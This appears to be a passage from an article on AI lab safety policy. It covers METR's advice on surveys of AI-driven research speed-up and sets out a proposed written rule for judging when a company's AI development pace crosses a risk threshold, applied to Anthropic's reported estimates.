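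METR recommended larger, neutrally worded surveys that either offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let respondents choose any percentage. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, including the efficiency of training algorithms and spending on research. A good survey can help explain a change in an index, but it should not be enough to clear a model by itself, because people often misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR had found in its earlier trials with programmers.

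### A written rule

A team can settle most of these disputes by writing a rule before it sees the next model's scores. The rule below is for a threshold based on pace. For a threshold based on a dangerous skill, the primary measure would instead be a direct test of that skill, and the backup would be a trial by outside experts that includes attempts to defeat the safeguards.

The rule should also limit how it can be changed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's policy gives senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto major advances, but the company can change the policy at any time. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold definitions had become more detailed by August. More detail is usually an improvement, but changing a definition after the scores are known can look like an attempt to get the preferred answer.

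| Part of the rule | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the company improving AI at least twice as fast as in a named earlier period, counting every model its researchers use? |
| Primary measure | The slope ratio on a fixed version of the company's index, dating each model by its first wide internal use and reporting at least three breakpoints |
| Backup measure | Evidence that does not use the same scores, such as trials on real research projects or the efficiency of training algorithms |
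| Which bound binds | If the upper end of the range reaches 2, begin monitoring and security measures. If the central estimate reaches 2, also delay training or internal use of stronger models. The range must include reasonable alternative assumptions as well as refits |
| Forecasts | Forecast the ratio six months ahead, with a range and the models expected. Apply the same limits to the forecast as to the observed ratio |
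| Cause | Assume that AI caused a substantial part of the rise unless current evidence shows otherwise. Review that evidence with every new model generation |
| Disagreement | Follow the more worrying measure while reviewers investigate for up to 30 days. If they cannot explain the difference, keep following it |
| Saturation | A test on which the model scores near the maximum cannot support a finding of "not crossed", and neither can a staff survey alone |
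| Who decides | A named officer who is not responsible for the release or for revenue. An outside evaluator sees the unredacted evidence and publishes whether it agrees |
| Revisions | Change the rule only at scheduled reviews, before anyone sees the next model's scores. Apply the old and new versions together once. Correct plain errors at any time, and publish both results |

Under this rule, Anthropic would probably have begun the monitoring and security measures in August, when it privately reported that a pace above 2 was plausible. On November 9, the observed estimate of 1.88 would have kept those measures in place without requiring a delay. The forecast behind the next day's filing would have required a delay if its central value was at least 2, and Anthropic would have had to publish that value in the system card.
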